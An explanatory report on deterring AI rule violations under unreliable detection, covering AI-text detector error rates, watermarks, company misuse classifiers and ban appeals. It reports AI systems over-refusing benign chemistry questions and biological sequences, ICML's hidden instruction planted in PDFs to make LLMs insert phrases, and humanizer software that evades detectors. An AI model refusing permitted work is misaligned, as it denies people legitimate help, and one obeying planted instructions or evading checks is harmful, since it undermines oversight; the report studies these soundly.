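# Deterrence and fairness when violations of AI rules are detected unreliably

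## What is an AI rule violation, and how can detection fail?

AI rules limit what people, companies and governments may do with AI systems, or require them to take certain steps before they build or release one. For example, a university might forbid essays written by a chatbot, and a legislature might require AI companies to publish safety plans. A violation is an act that a rule forbids or a failure to do what it requires. A party that breaks a rule is a violator, and a party that follows it is a complier.

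Enforcers rarely see a violation happen. They infer it from indirect evidence, such as the style of a text, the requests an account sends or the electricity a data centre uses, all of which is sometimes misleading. As a result, some violators escape, which weakens deterrence (the reduction in violations that comes from making compliance more attractive than violation), and others who complied are wrongly accused or penalised.

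A harmful act is a violation only if a rule covers it. Otherwise, there is no violation to detect or miss. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state's law did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models, however serious it was.

### Four kinds of rule

Many rules limit the use of AI in a piece of work, such as an essay, a court filing or a review. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned one of two policies to each of its reviewers, the researchers who judge submitted papers. Policy A banned large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. They hid an instruction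 in the PDF of every paper that an LLM could read but a human reader could not. It instructed the LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in any review. A review that contained the phrases was evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to an LLM. Reviewers who broke Policy A could have their own submissions rejected, and the conference rejected 497 papers for this reason.

AI companies set rules for their customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prohibits weapons development in its usage policy, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* from ConductAtlas, an archive of such documents. Anthropic checks its users itself, and its *System Trust and Reporting* describes a Safeguards Team that builds the detection and monitoring systems. To find images of child abuse, for example, the company matches uploads against known material and uses machine-learning classifiers to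 find uncatalogued material. Penalties range from a warning through suspension to termination, and banned users can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes bans under several rules, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban.

Legislatures have begun to impose duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must write and publish a safety framework and then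 follow it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Most of the evidence about compliance with SB 53 comes from the companies it regulates. They publish the frameworks and must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The National Law Review notes that the law also protects employees who report violations. Outside groups check the published documents for discrepancies, but only the state's Attorney General can sue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

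States have so far agreed on little that anyone could check. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An inspector would need more definite terms, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats converting broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task.

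Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe one possible checkable limit in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. No state has adopted it. The United States and China would lead verification, each with its own effort, using chip supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. A breach would lead to sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into confirming that the computing a state declares was what the state claims, and confirming that it has no undeclared computing elsewhere.

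### From act to penalty

Enforcement of all these rules follows the same steps. Somebody commits an act, the act leaves a signal, an enforcer compares the signal with a threshold, and a penalty may follow if the signal is strong enough. For example, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, explains that detectors for AI-written text give each text a score, where a higher score means that AI authorship is more likely, and label the text as AI-generated if the score passes the threshold. That label is a flag, a signal that somebody has probably broken the rule.

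The threshold can be a judgment rather than a number. For example, an Attorney General who compares a company's safety framework with its latest release must decide how much discrepancy justifies a lawsuit. The signal can also come from something other than the forbidden act. Baker and colleagues observe that when a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, treaty partners could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal a violation in itself.

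Flagging a possible violation and penalising someone for it are separate decisions, and a penalty can require more evidence than a flag. The standard of proof sets how much more. At ICML, a person inspected every flagged review before the organisers acted, partly because an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review.

Detection can fail at any step. An LLM may not follow the planted instruction, so the violation leaves no signal, though most models followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. A careful violator may delete the phrases. Someone who complied with the rule may also produce the signal by chance.

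Take 10,000 submissions under a rule that bans AI, and suppose that 1,000 of them break it. A detector catches 90% of the violations and flags 1% of the compliant work. Each submission then ends in one of four ways:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Compliant submissions | 90 wrongly flagged | 8,910 rightly cleared | 9,000 |

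Four rates summarize the table. The false positive rate, α, is the share of compliers the detector flags, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. The miss rate, β, is the share of violators it fails to flag, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate is 1 − β, or 90%. The base rate, b, is the share of violators among everyone checked, or 10%. For N cases, the expected number of wrong flags is N(1 − b)α and the expected number of misses is Nbβ.

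The false positive rate, α, is the share of compliers who are flagged, so a rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of flags are wrong. The probability of guilt given a flag also depends on the base rate of violations.

An enforcer in a real case cannot fill in this table, because they can see which submissions the detector flagged but not which row each submission belongs to. To estimate α and β, someone has to run the detector on material whose origin is known, as Jabarian and Imas did with verified human passages and AI-written counterparts. The resulting rates hold for real submissions only to the extent that those submissions resemble the test material.

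### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer compliers but misses more violators. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes how an institution can make this tradeoff explicit. The institution first sets the largest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, and then compares detectors under that cap.

A simple model shows how steep the exchange can be. Suppose that the scores of compliant submissions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of violations follow a curve of the same width centred on d. With the threshold at t,

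α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = Φ(t − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Setting d = 3.61 and t = 2.33 gives the detector in the example. The other rows show what happens when the threshold moves, and then when the evidence improves.

| Evidence | Threshold t | α | β | Wrongly flagged (of 9,000) | Missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, d = 3.61 | 1.64 | 5% | 2.5% | 450 | 25 |
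| One reading, d = 3.61 | 2.33 | 1% | 10% | 90 | 100 |
| One reading, d = 3.61 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 30% | 9 | about 300 |
| Average of two independent readings, d = 5.10 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 9 | 22 |

Down the first three rows, every fall in wrong flags comes with a rise in misses. The two curves overlap, and moving t only changes which part of the overlap the detector misjudges. To reduce both errors at once, the enforcer has to pull the curves apart, and that takes better evidence. In the last row a second reading of the same quality does it: averaging two independent scores shrinks the random variation, so the distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, grows by a factor of √2. (Real scores need not follow bell curves, and two detectors that share a weakness are not independent, so the gain in practice may be much smaller.)

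For the same reason, violations are harder to detect when there is little evidence. A short passage gives a detector less to analyse, so the curves move closer together. The commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages of under 50 words.

A detection method can also have a very low false positive rate but miss many violations. ICML's hidden phrases were a planted signal, a mark placed in a document in advance so that AI use leaves a trace with a calculable false positive rate. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. They also concede that the method is easy to evade and may catch only the most careless users, so its miss rate is unknown and could be high.

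### Three sources of error

The bell curves describe noisy measurement, in which the rule is clear and the right party is under examination but the signal is only loosely related to the act. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the official guidelines accept estimates of that quantity within a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that used 0.9 × 10^25 operations could estimate 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. One that used 1.2 × 10^25 could estimate 0.84 × 10^25 and appear to be exempt.

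Some measurement error is systematic. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing and found that the editing raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. An author whose style resembles AI output will keep receiving high scores however often the detector runs. In other cases, the wording of a request is not enough to identify a violation. Anthropic lets security researchers apply for adjusted safeguards for authorised work, so the same request may be legitimate from one account and a violation from another.

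Vague rules cause a different kind of error, because people disagree about which row of the table a case belongs in. Copy-editing is the standard hard case. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish 300 human-written texts to varying degrees, then tested the results with a range of detectors. When GPT-4o made only minimal changes, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts, depending on the detector. Saha and Feizi treat these flags as false positives, but a false positive rate for polished text can't be calculated until someone decides whether polishing is a violation. ICML's Policy A prohibited reviewers from asking a chatbot to polish a review, so the flags would be correct under that policy, while Policy B allowed it.

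Even Policy A left some cases unclear. It excused the inadvertent use of LLMs inside tools such as spelling and grammar checkers, but it is arguable whether a reviewer who knowingly accepted a sentence rewritten by such a tool broke the rule. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejects papers that make undisclosed "extensive usage" of LLMs, a phrase with no obvious cut-off.

The same problem has arisen under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and held that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently over long periods. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read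 the documents and saw no ambiguity. Clearer wording would have settled what the framework required, but perhaps not whether OpenAI had complied, because OpenAI also acknowledges that it has no definitive test for such independence and relies on proxies.

Finally, the enforcer may have good evidence of a real violation and still blame the wrong party. A thief with a stolen password can get the owner's account banned. A company from one country can rent a data centre in another, and an inspector who measures the power supply may learn that somebody trained a large model there without learning who. Among the 10,000 submissions, a mistake of this kind would count twice, as one violator missed and one complier wrongly flagged. To avoid such mistakes, the enforcer needs evidence that ties the act to a party, which more precise measurement of the act does not provide.

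Rule-makers can avoid part of the problem by assigning responsibility in advance. ICML's phrases could show that a paper had passed through an LLM, but not whether the reviewer or a helper had put it there. The conference made reviewers responsible for the entire content of their reviews. But when the organisers rejected a paper because of what one author had done as a reviewer, they also penalised any co-authors, whom nobody had accused.

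## How often do AI-text detectors accuse the wrong person?

The false positive rate of an AI-text detector is fairly easy to measure. Almost everything published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 was written by people, so a detector that flags text from before then has almost certainly made a mistake. Several groups have run this test on current tools. The best tools wrongly flag well under 1% of human writing that no AI has edited, while some others on the market flag most of it. When an AI has polished a person's text, even the best tools flag a large share, and whether those flags are mistakes depends on whether the rule allows such editing.

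### How the detectors work

Many commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects and labels human and AI texts, then adjusts a neural network until it scores the AI texts high and the human texts low. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI and train it further on them.

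A classifier can fail badly on text unlike its training examples. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial tools and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa flagged 95% of their human-written passages as AI-generated.

Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. A detector can run such a model over a finished text and read off the probability of each word that the author actually used, p₁ to pₙ. The usual summary of these numbers is the perplexity:

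perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually generate likely words. GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across the text.

Some human writing is predictable too. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. This may be why, in late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from the science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book. It also complicates the tests below, most of which use published writing, because a detector that measures predictability may do worse on a well-known article than on a student's unpublished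 essay. A trained classifier could instead do better on published writing if its developer trained it on the same public collections that the testers used.

A watermark is a pattern that the maker of a model builds into the model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division at every word, and the model favours green words as it writes. People who don't know the key use green words about half the time, whatever their style, so the false positive rate follows from the arithmetic of coin tosses. In a text of 200 words, the chance of 130 or more green ones is

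α = Σ C(200, k) / 2²⁰⁰, summed over k = 130 to 200, which is about 0.000013,

or 1 in 75,000. The maker can pick a threshold for any α they like without testing a single human essay. Short texts give less protection: chance alone produces 33 or more green words out of 50, nearly the same proportion, 1.6% of the time. (The sum treats each word as a separate toss, so a text that repeats its phrases needs a correction.)

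ICML's hidden phrases had the same advantage. But a watermark identifies only text from models whose makers add one, and Requarth (2026) points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that AI companies have little incentive to do so. A school that doesn't know where an essay came from usually has to use a classifier or a predictability measure, and nobody can calculate their error rates in advance.

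### Tests on human writing

Epoch AI collected 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 authors. Each passage was about 500 words long, and the set was split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction. Epoch AI also had three recent models write 297 passages from short prompts, and no detector missed more than two.

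Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram did best in both this test and Epoch AI's, but the results for the other two tools differed, and Originality.ai's rate was more than 30 times higher in Epoch AI's test. The two tests used different tool versions, passages and thresholds, with Epoch AI taking each tool's own verdict at its default setting. Originality.ai flagged few human passages in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, but it also missed many AI-written ones, including 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

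Comparing detectors at the same threshold can mislead, because a score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors. GPTZero's false positive rate in this test stayed at 0.7% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Jabarian and Imas therefore adjust each detector's threshold to meet the same preset limit on false positives, which they call a policy cap. Under the strictest cap they tried, 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the passages from most models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under that cap and much better when it rose to 1%.

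A detector could meet the strictest cap, 0.01%, only by wrongly flagging none of the 1,992 passages, because a single wrong flag is already 0.05%. The test therefore could not distinguish a detector that errs once in 10,000 texts from one that errs once in 3,000. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure performance, which overstates how well every tool performs.

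A larger, separate set of human texts avoids both problems. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes choosing thresholds with 30,925 human-written abstracts from papers that were not used to train any detector. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of the human scores, so about 309 of the 30,925 abstracts score above it. Because the threshold depends only on human writing, a new language model does not change the false positive rate. It may change the miss rate, so the study tests its detectors on rewrites by 23 model versions.

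### The 68.6% figure

*AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative*, by Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and two colleagues, reports a much higher false positive rate. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), the team took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer-security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models write a clone of each, and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

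Two of the five tools performed well, so 68.6% is no more typical of detectors than 0.05%. The low end of the range agrees with the other two tests. The choice of tools most likely explains the high end, although the university's account does not name them. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram scored every article 0% AI, and Originality.ai scored each one 0% or 1%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%. Ten articles are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that some tools on sale can't recognise ordinary human prose.

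The threshold can matter almost as much. A publisher that rejected everything ZeroGPT scored above 50% would have rejected four of the Guild's ten articles. It would have rejected seven with a threshold of 20%, and none with a threshold of 80%. Few users could say where the threshold ought to be, because it is unclear what the percentage means. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor who sees a result of "98% AI-generated". That might be the probability that an AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI.

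The type of text probably explains less. Security papers are technical, but Epoch AI's three detectors together made only one mistake on 165 passages of scientific writing.

### What zero errors can prove

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is α, the chance of no wrong flags in n independent human texts is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of α at which that chance falls to 5%:

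α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 0 flags in 495 passages, the bound is 0.6%. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 text in 200 would still make no mistakes on Epoch AI's test about 8% of the time.

The formula assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch AI notes that its human passages are not fully independent, because each author supplied five. If a detector reacts to an author's style, it will tend to flag all five or none, so the extra four add little information. In the extreme case, the test contains only 99 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 3%. The correct upper bound is between 0.6% and 3%, depending on how similar each author's passages are to one another.

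Other tests with no wrong flags have the same limitation. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues ran 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for the same two tools in a test on 200 texts.

| Test | Tools with no wrong flags | Human texts | 95% upper bound if independent |
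|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 1,992 | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram, GPTZero | 495 | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram, GPTZero | 306 | 1.0% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram, GPTZero | 200 | 1.5% |

Vendors claim more than any of these tests could establish. Pangram puts its false positive rate at 1 in 10,000, according to Requarth. Even a test with no false positives would need about 30,000 independent human texts to support that figure. Pangram's *AI Detector* website advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy", a different measure that counts both false positives and missed AI texts. A detector with 99.9% accuracy makes ten errors on 10,000 texts, and all ten could be false accusations. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Turnitin, which many universities use, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences.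 At 4%, a human-written essay of 30 sentences would contain about one wrongly flagged sentence on average.

The best check on the 1 in 10,000 comes from real, unpublished essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to an American master's programme, three years of which came in before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI for an average of 0.3% of the applicants in those years. Applicants wrote at least five essays each. If each flagged applicant had one flagged essay out of five, the rate per essay was about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. That is a very low rate, and still about six times what the company claims. (A few applicants may have used earlier AI models, and Pangram has since released newer versions.)

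Even a small false-positive rate adds up when an institution checks the same people repeatedly. Requarth reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who accepted the rate of 1 in 10,000 and supposed that instructors checked everything a student submitted. Over four years and 500 to 1,000 pieces of work, 5% to 10% of students would face a false accusation at least once. At a rate of 1 in 1,700, the share would be roughly 25% to 45%. Both results assume that errors fall at random. If a detector keeps misjudging the same few writing styles, fewer students will face a false accusation, but some of them will face several.

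### Edited and mixed text

All these rates are for text written entirely by humans. Much of what people now submit is written partly by AI. Archives from before ChatGPT contain no such text, so researchers have to produce it themselves.

Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of their abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram had flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the polished versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero flagged 49%. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly changed these rates, so an institution that required a slightly higher score would not protect people who polish their work with AI.

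Karr and colleagues treat the polishing as a stand-in for help that many guidelines permit, and call these rates a "false-positive risk". That reading is generous, because the model rewrote the text, which goes further than a grammar check. But they are right that a score cannot show how the author and the model divided the work. An author who did all the thinking and had a model tidy the sentences could get a high score, and so could one who handed over the whole task.

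Some detectors now offer a third label, "mixed", for documents that are part human and part AI. This label helps catch partial AI use, but it also leads to many more mistakes on human writing. NPR cites a study of 160 academic papers from June 2026 in which Pangram, the most accurate of four tools, identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text. In the years before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled as "AI" 0.0% to 0.1% of the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues examined. Counting "mixed" as a flag too raised the rate to 1.4% to 2.8% of essays, and 6% to 12% of applicants. A university that penalises both labels therefore can't rely on an error rate measured for the "AI" label alone.

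Labels for partly edited text may also be unstable. Requarth describes how James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* rechecked three opinion pieces that a University of Maryland study had labelled with Pangram. One had gone from "mixed" to 100% human, and another from "AI" to 44% AI. The writer of the first piece said he used ChatGPT to check his grammar but did not paste its output into his drafts, and the writer of the second said he did not use AI at all. Nobody else can confirm either account, so we cannot tell which labels were wrong.

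### When a measured rate does not carry over

In Epoch AI's test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero labelled any of the 495 human passages "mixed". At its error rate on the admissions essays, Pangram would have given that label to about ten passages. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI tested a later version of Pangram, but the writing also differed. Epoch AI's passages came from well-known writers, while the essays came from applicants, many of them international, answering set questions in 250 to 500 words.

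How a file is prepared can change the result. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting codes before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Epoch AI also removed titles and headings. An instructor who pastes in a whole document may well see more wrong flags than either test found.

Detectors also differ in where they go wrong. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared an open version of Pangram with Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on web pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged fewer pages than Binoculars on government and university sites, but more on commercial ones. In a test on languages other than English, Binoculars detected only 15% of the AI text. *Style as a Confound* compared detector scores for texts before and after professional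 editing. The change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors, so sensitivity to style is not inherent to detection.

Flag rates can differ between two kinds of writing because AI use differs, even if the detector's error rates are the same. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Unless theologians' style has changed a great deal since then, much of the gap probably reflects real use of AI.

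Old writing from a source is the best guide to a detector's errors on new writing from that source. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022 to estimate a separate false positive rate for each combination of detector, language, type of site and text length, and allowed those rates to change afterwards. A university could estimate its own rates from essays in its archive. The archive will become less useful with time, because tools change and, as Requarth argues, people are picking up the habits of AI prose from what they read.

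Results for early detectors are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, seven tools wrongly flagged an average of 61% of a set of essays by non-native English writers, but *Who Wrote This?* cautions that this figure may not hold for current systems. Requarth had written that detectors were good only for measuring trends across many texts. In April 2026, after speaking to independent computer scientists, he corrected this and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on text that is entirely AI-written.

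### Evasion

Detectors miss far more AI text when someone tries to disguise it. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each tool missed about a quarter of the passages. The University of Florida reports that a trivial change to the model's instructions sharply reduced the detectors' reliability.

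Companies also sell software that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that one such product made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI passages, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Karr and colleagues tried a different product in 2026, and more than 96% of the AI rewrites escaped both tools. They did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so a careful reader might have noticed problems in some of them. But the detectors were at least nine times as likely to flag an author who only had an abstract polished as one who then ran it through the disguising software.

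## How do AI companies detect misuse, and how often do they err?

AI companies look for misuse with automated classifiers, and employees review some of the flagged cases. Outsiders can't calculate how often the whole process goes wrong. Researchers can test an AI-text detector on writing from before ChatGPT, but they have no similar archive of chatbot conversations that are certain to be innocent. Some companies publish how many accounts they ban and how many bans they reverse, but these figures are a weaker measure of errors than they seem. Tests of individual systems are more informative, and have found false refusal rates from under 2% on ordinary chemistry questions to more than a third on harmless biological sequences.

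### From a flag to a police report

According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect a specific type of violation. Several can monitor the same conversation at once. The company recognises known child-abuse images by their hashes, or digital fingerprints. OpenAI uses similar tools and also acts on user reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

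The mildest response is to refuse to answer, which needs no human. In more serious cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, looks at the user's behaviour over time, and then dismisses the case, escalates it or bans the user. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, a smaller team investigates further, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI may also warn a user before taking any other action.

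Companies use reviewers to correct classifiers, which can flag violent language without distinguishing a user who is writing a novel from one who is planning a crime. But reviewers can correct only the flags they have time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A violator can therefore escape even when a classifier flags the message correctly.

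### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes totals for all three. The late 2024 figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the late 2025 figures for appeals and reversals come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces the company's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
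| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The bans may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement only in terms of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A ban based on a user's location can be wrong for quite different reasons than a ban for weapons development.

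Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but more than 96% of banned users did not appeal, so the share of all bans that were wrong is unknown. If every reversal corrected a real mistake and all the other bans were right, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If the bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, the share was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The false positive rate, which is the share of all compliant users whom Anthropic bans, is also unknown because the company does not publish how many compliant users it has.

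The true share is probably below 10.6%, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer who has lost one of a hundred accounts. Some reversals may also be second chances for users who did break a rule. But the share could be higher, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may reject some valid ones.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed directly to them. Those decisions include removing a post or making it less visible, so comparing this rate with the rate for Anthropic's bans does not show which decisions are more accurate.

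OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no overall total for bans, appeals or reversals. It reports 126,597 referrals in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, including 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. OpenAI also files detailed data in the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under the same heading as suspensions, so reading the suspension figures as bans would overestimate the number of bans. The company also counts an item more than once if it took several actions against that item.

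### False refusals in tests

Researchers measure false refusals by giving a system harmless requests and counting how many it blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested classifiers on chemistry questions from two standard sets of exam questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad general test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems. They lacked the expertise to tell difficult legitimate questions from dangerous ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while resisting misuse equally well, so the 2025 rates may not hold for newer systems.

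Few people ask graduate-level chemistry questions, so a classifier can have a low average false positive rate across all users and still obstruct much of a chemist's work.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins and others benign. Sometimes a model refused to engage with a sequence at all:

| Model | Benign sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
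|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5, with less than a fifth of the false refusals. Haiku 4.5 never refused a benign sequence because of a suspected hazard, but it also let every toxin through. A low rate of false refusals is therefore worth little unless the tester also reports how much real misuse the system stopped. (The test measured the behaviour of whole models, so these are not error rates for a misuse classifier alone.)

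### Matching the threshold to the response

The more a response could harm an innocent person, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A chemist whose question is wrongly refused can rephrase it or open a textbook. A wrongful ban may cut someone off from a tool they need for work. A mistaken police report exposes private conversations to strangers and may bring armed officers to the user's door.

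Take the imaginary detector from the first section, which missed 10% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that a company runs it on 10 million harmless conversations. The company could set the threshold at any of these levels:

| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 30% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 10 | 87% |

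The threshold in the first row might be acceptable if the only consequence is a refused answer. It would be unacceptable for police reports, because officers would receive 100,000 reports about innocent people. The threshold in the last row would avoid almost all of those false reports, but the company would miss most of the real threats. No threshold makes this classifier accurate enough to justify a police report on its own, so the company needs more evidence first, such as the rest of the conversation and a trained reviewer's judgment.

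How many false alarms a company should accept also depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. A spam filter that misses one more message does little harm, because somebody can delete it. A missed attempt to build a biological weapon could lead to thousands of deaths, so a company may reasonably block some legitimate biology questions to reduce that risk. Reporting all the biologists who asked them to the police would be much harder to justify.

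In effect, OpenAI needs no evidence against an individual to withhold some information about attacks and weapons, but it still needs a credible and imminent risk to call the police. The company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits apply to users of all ages. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

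### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

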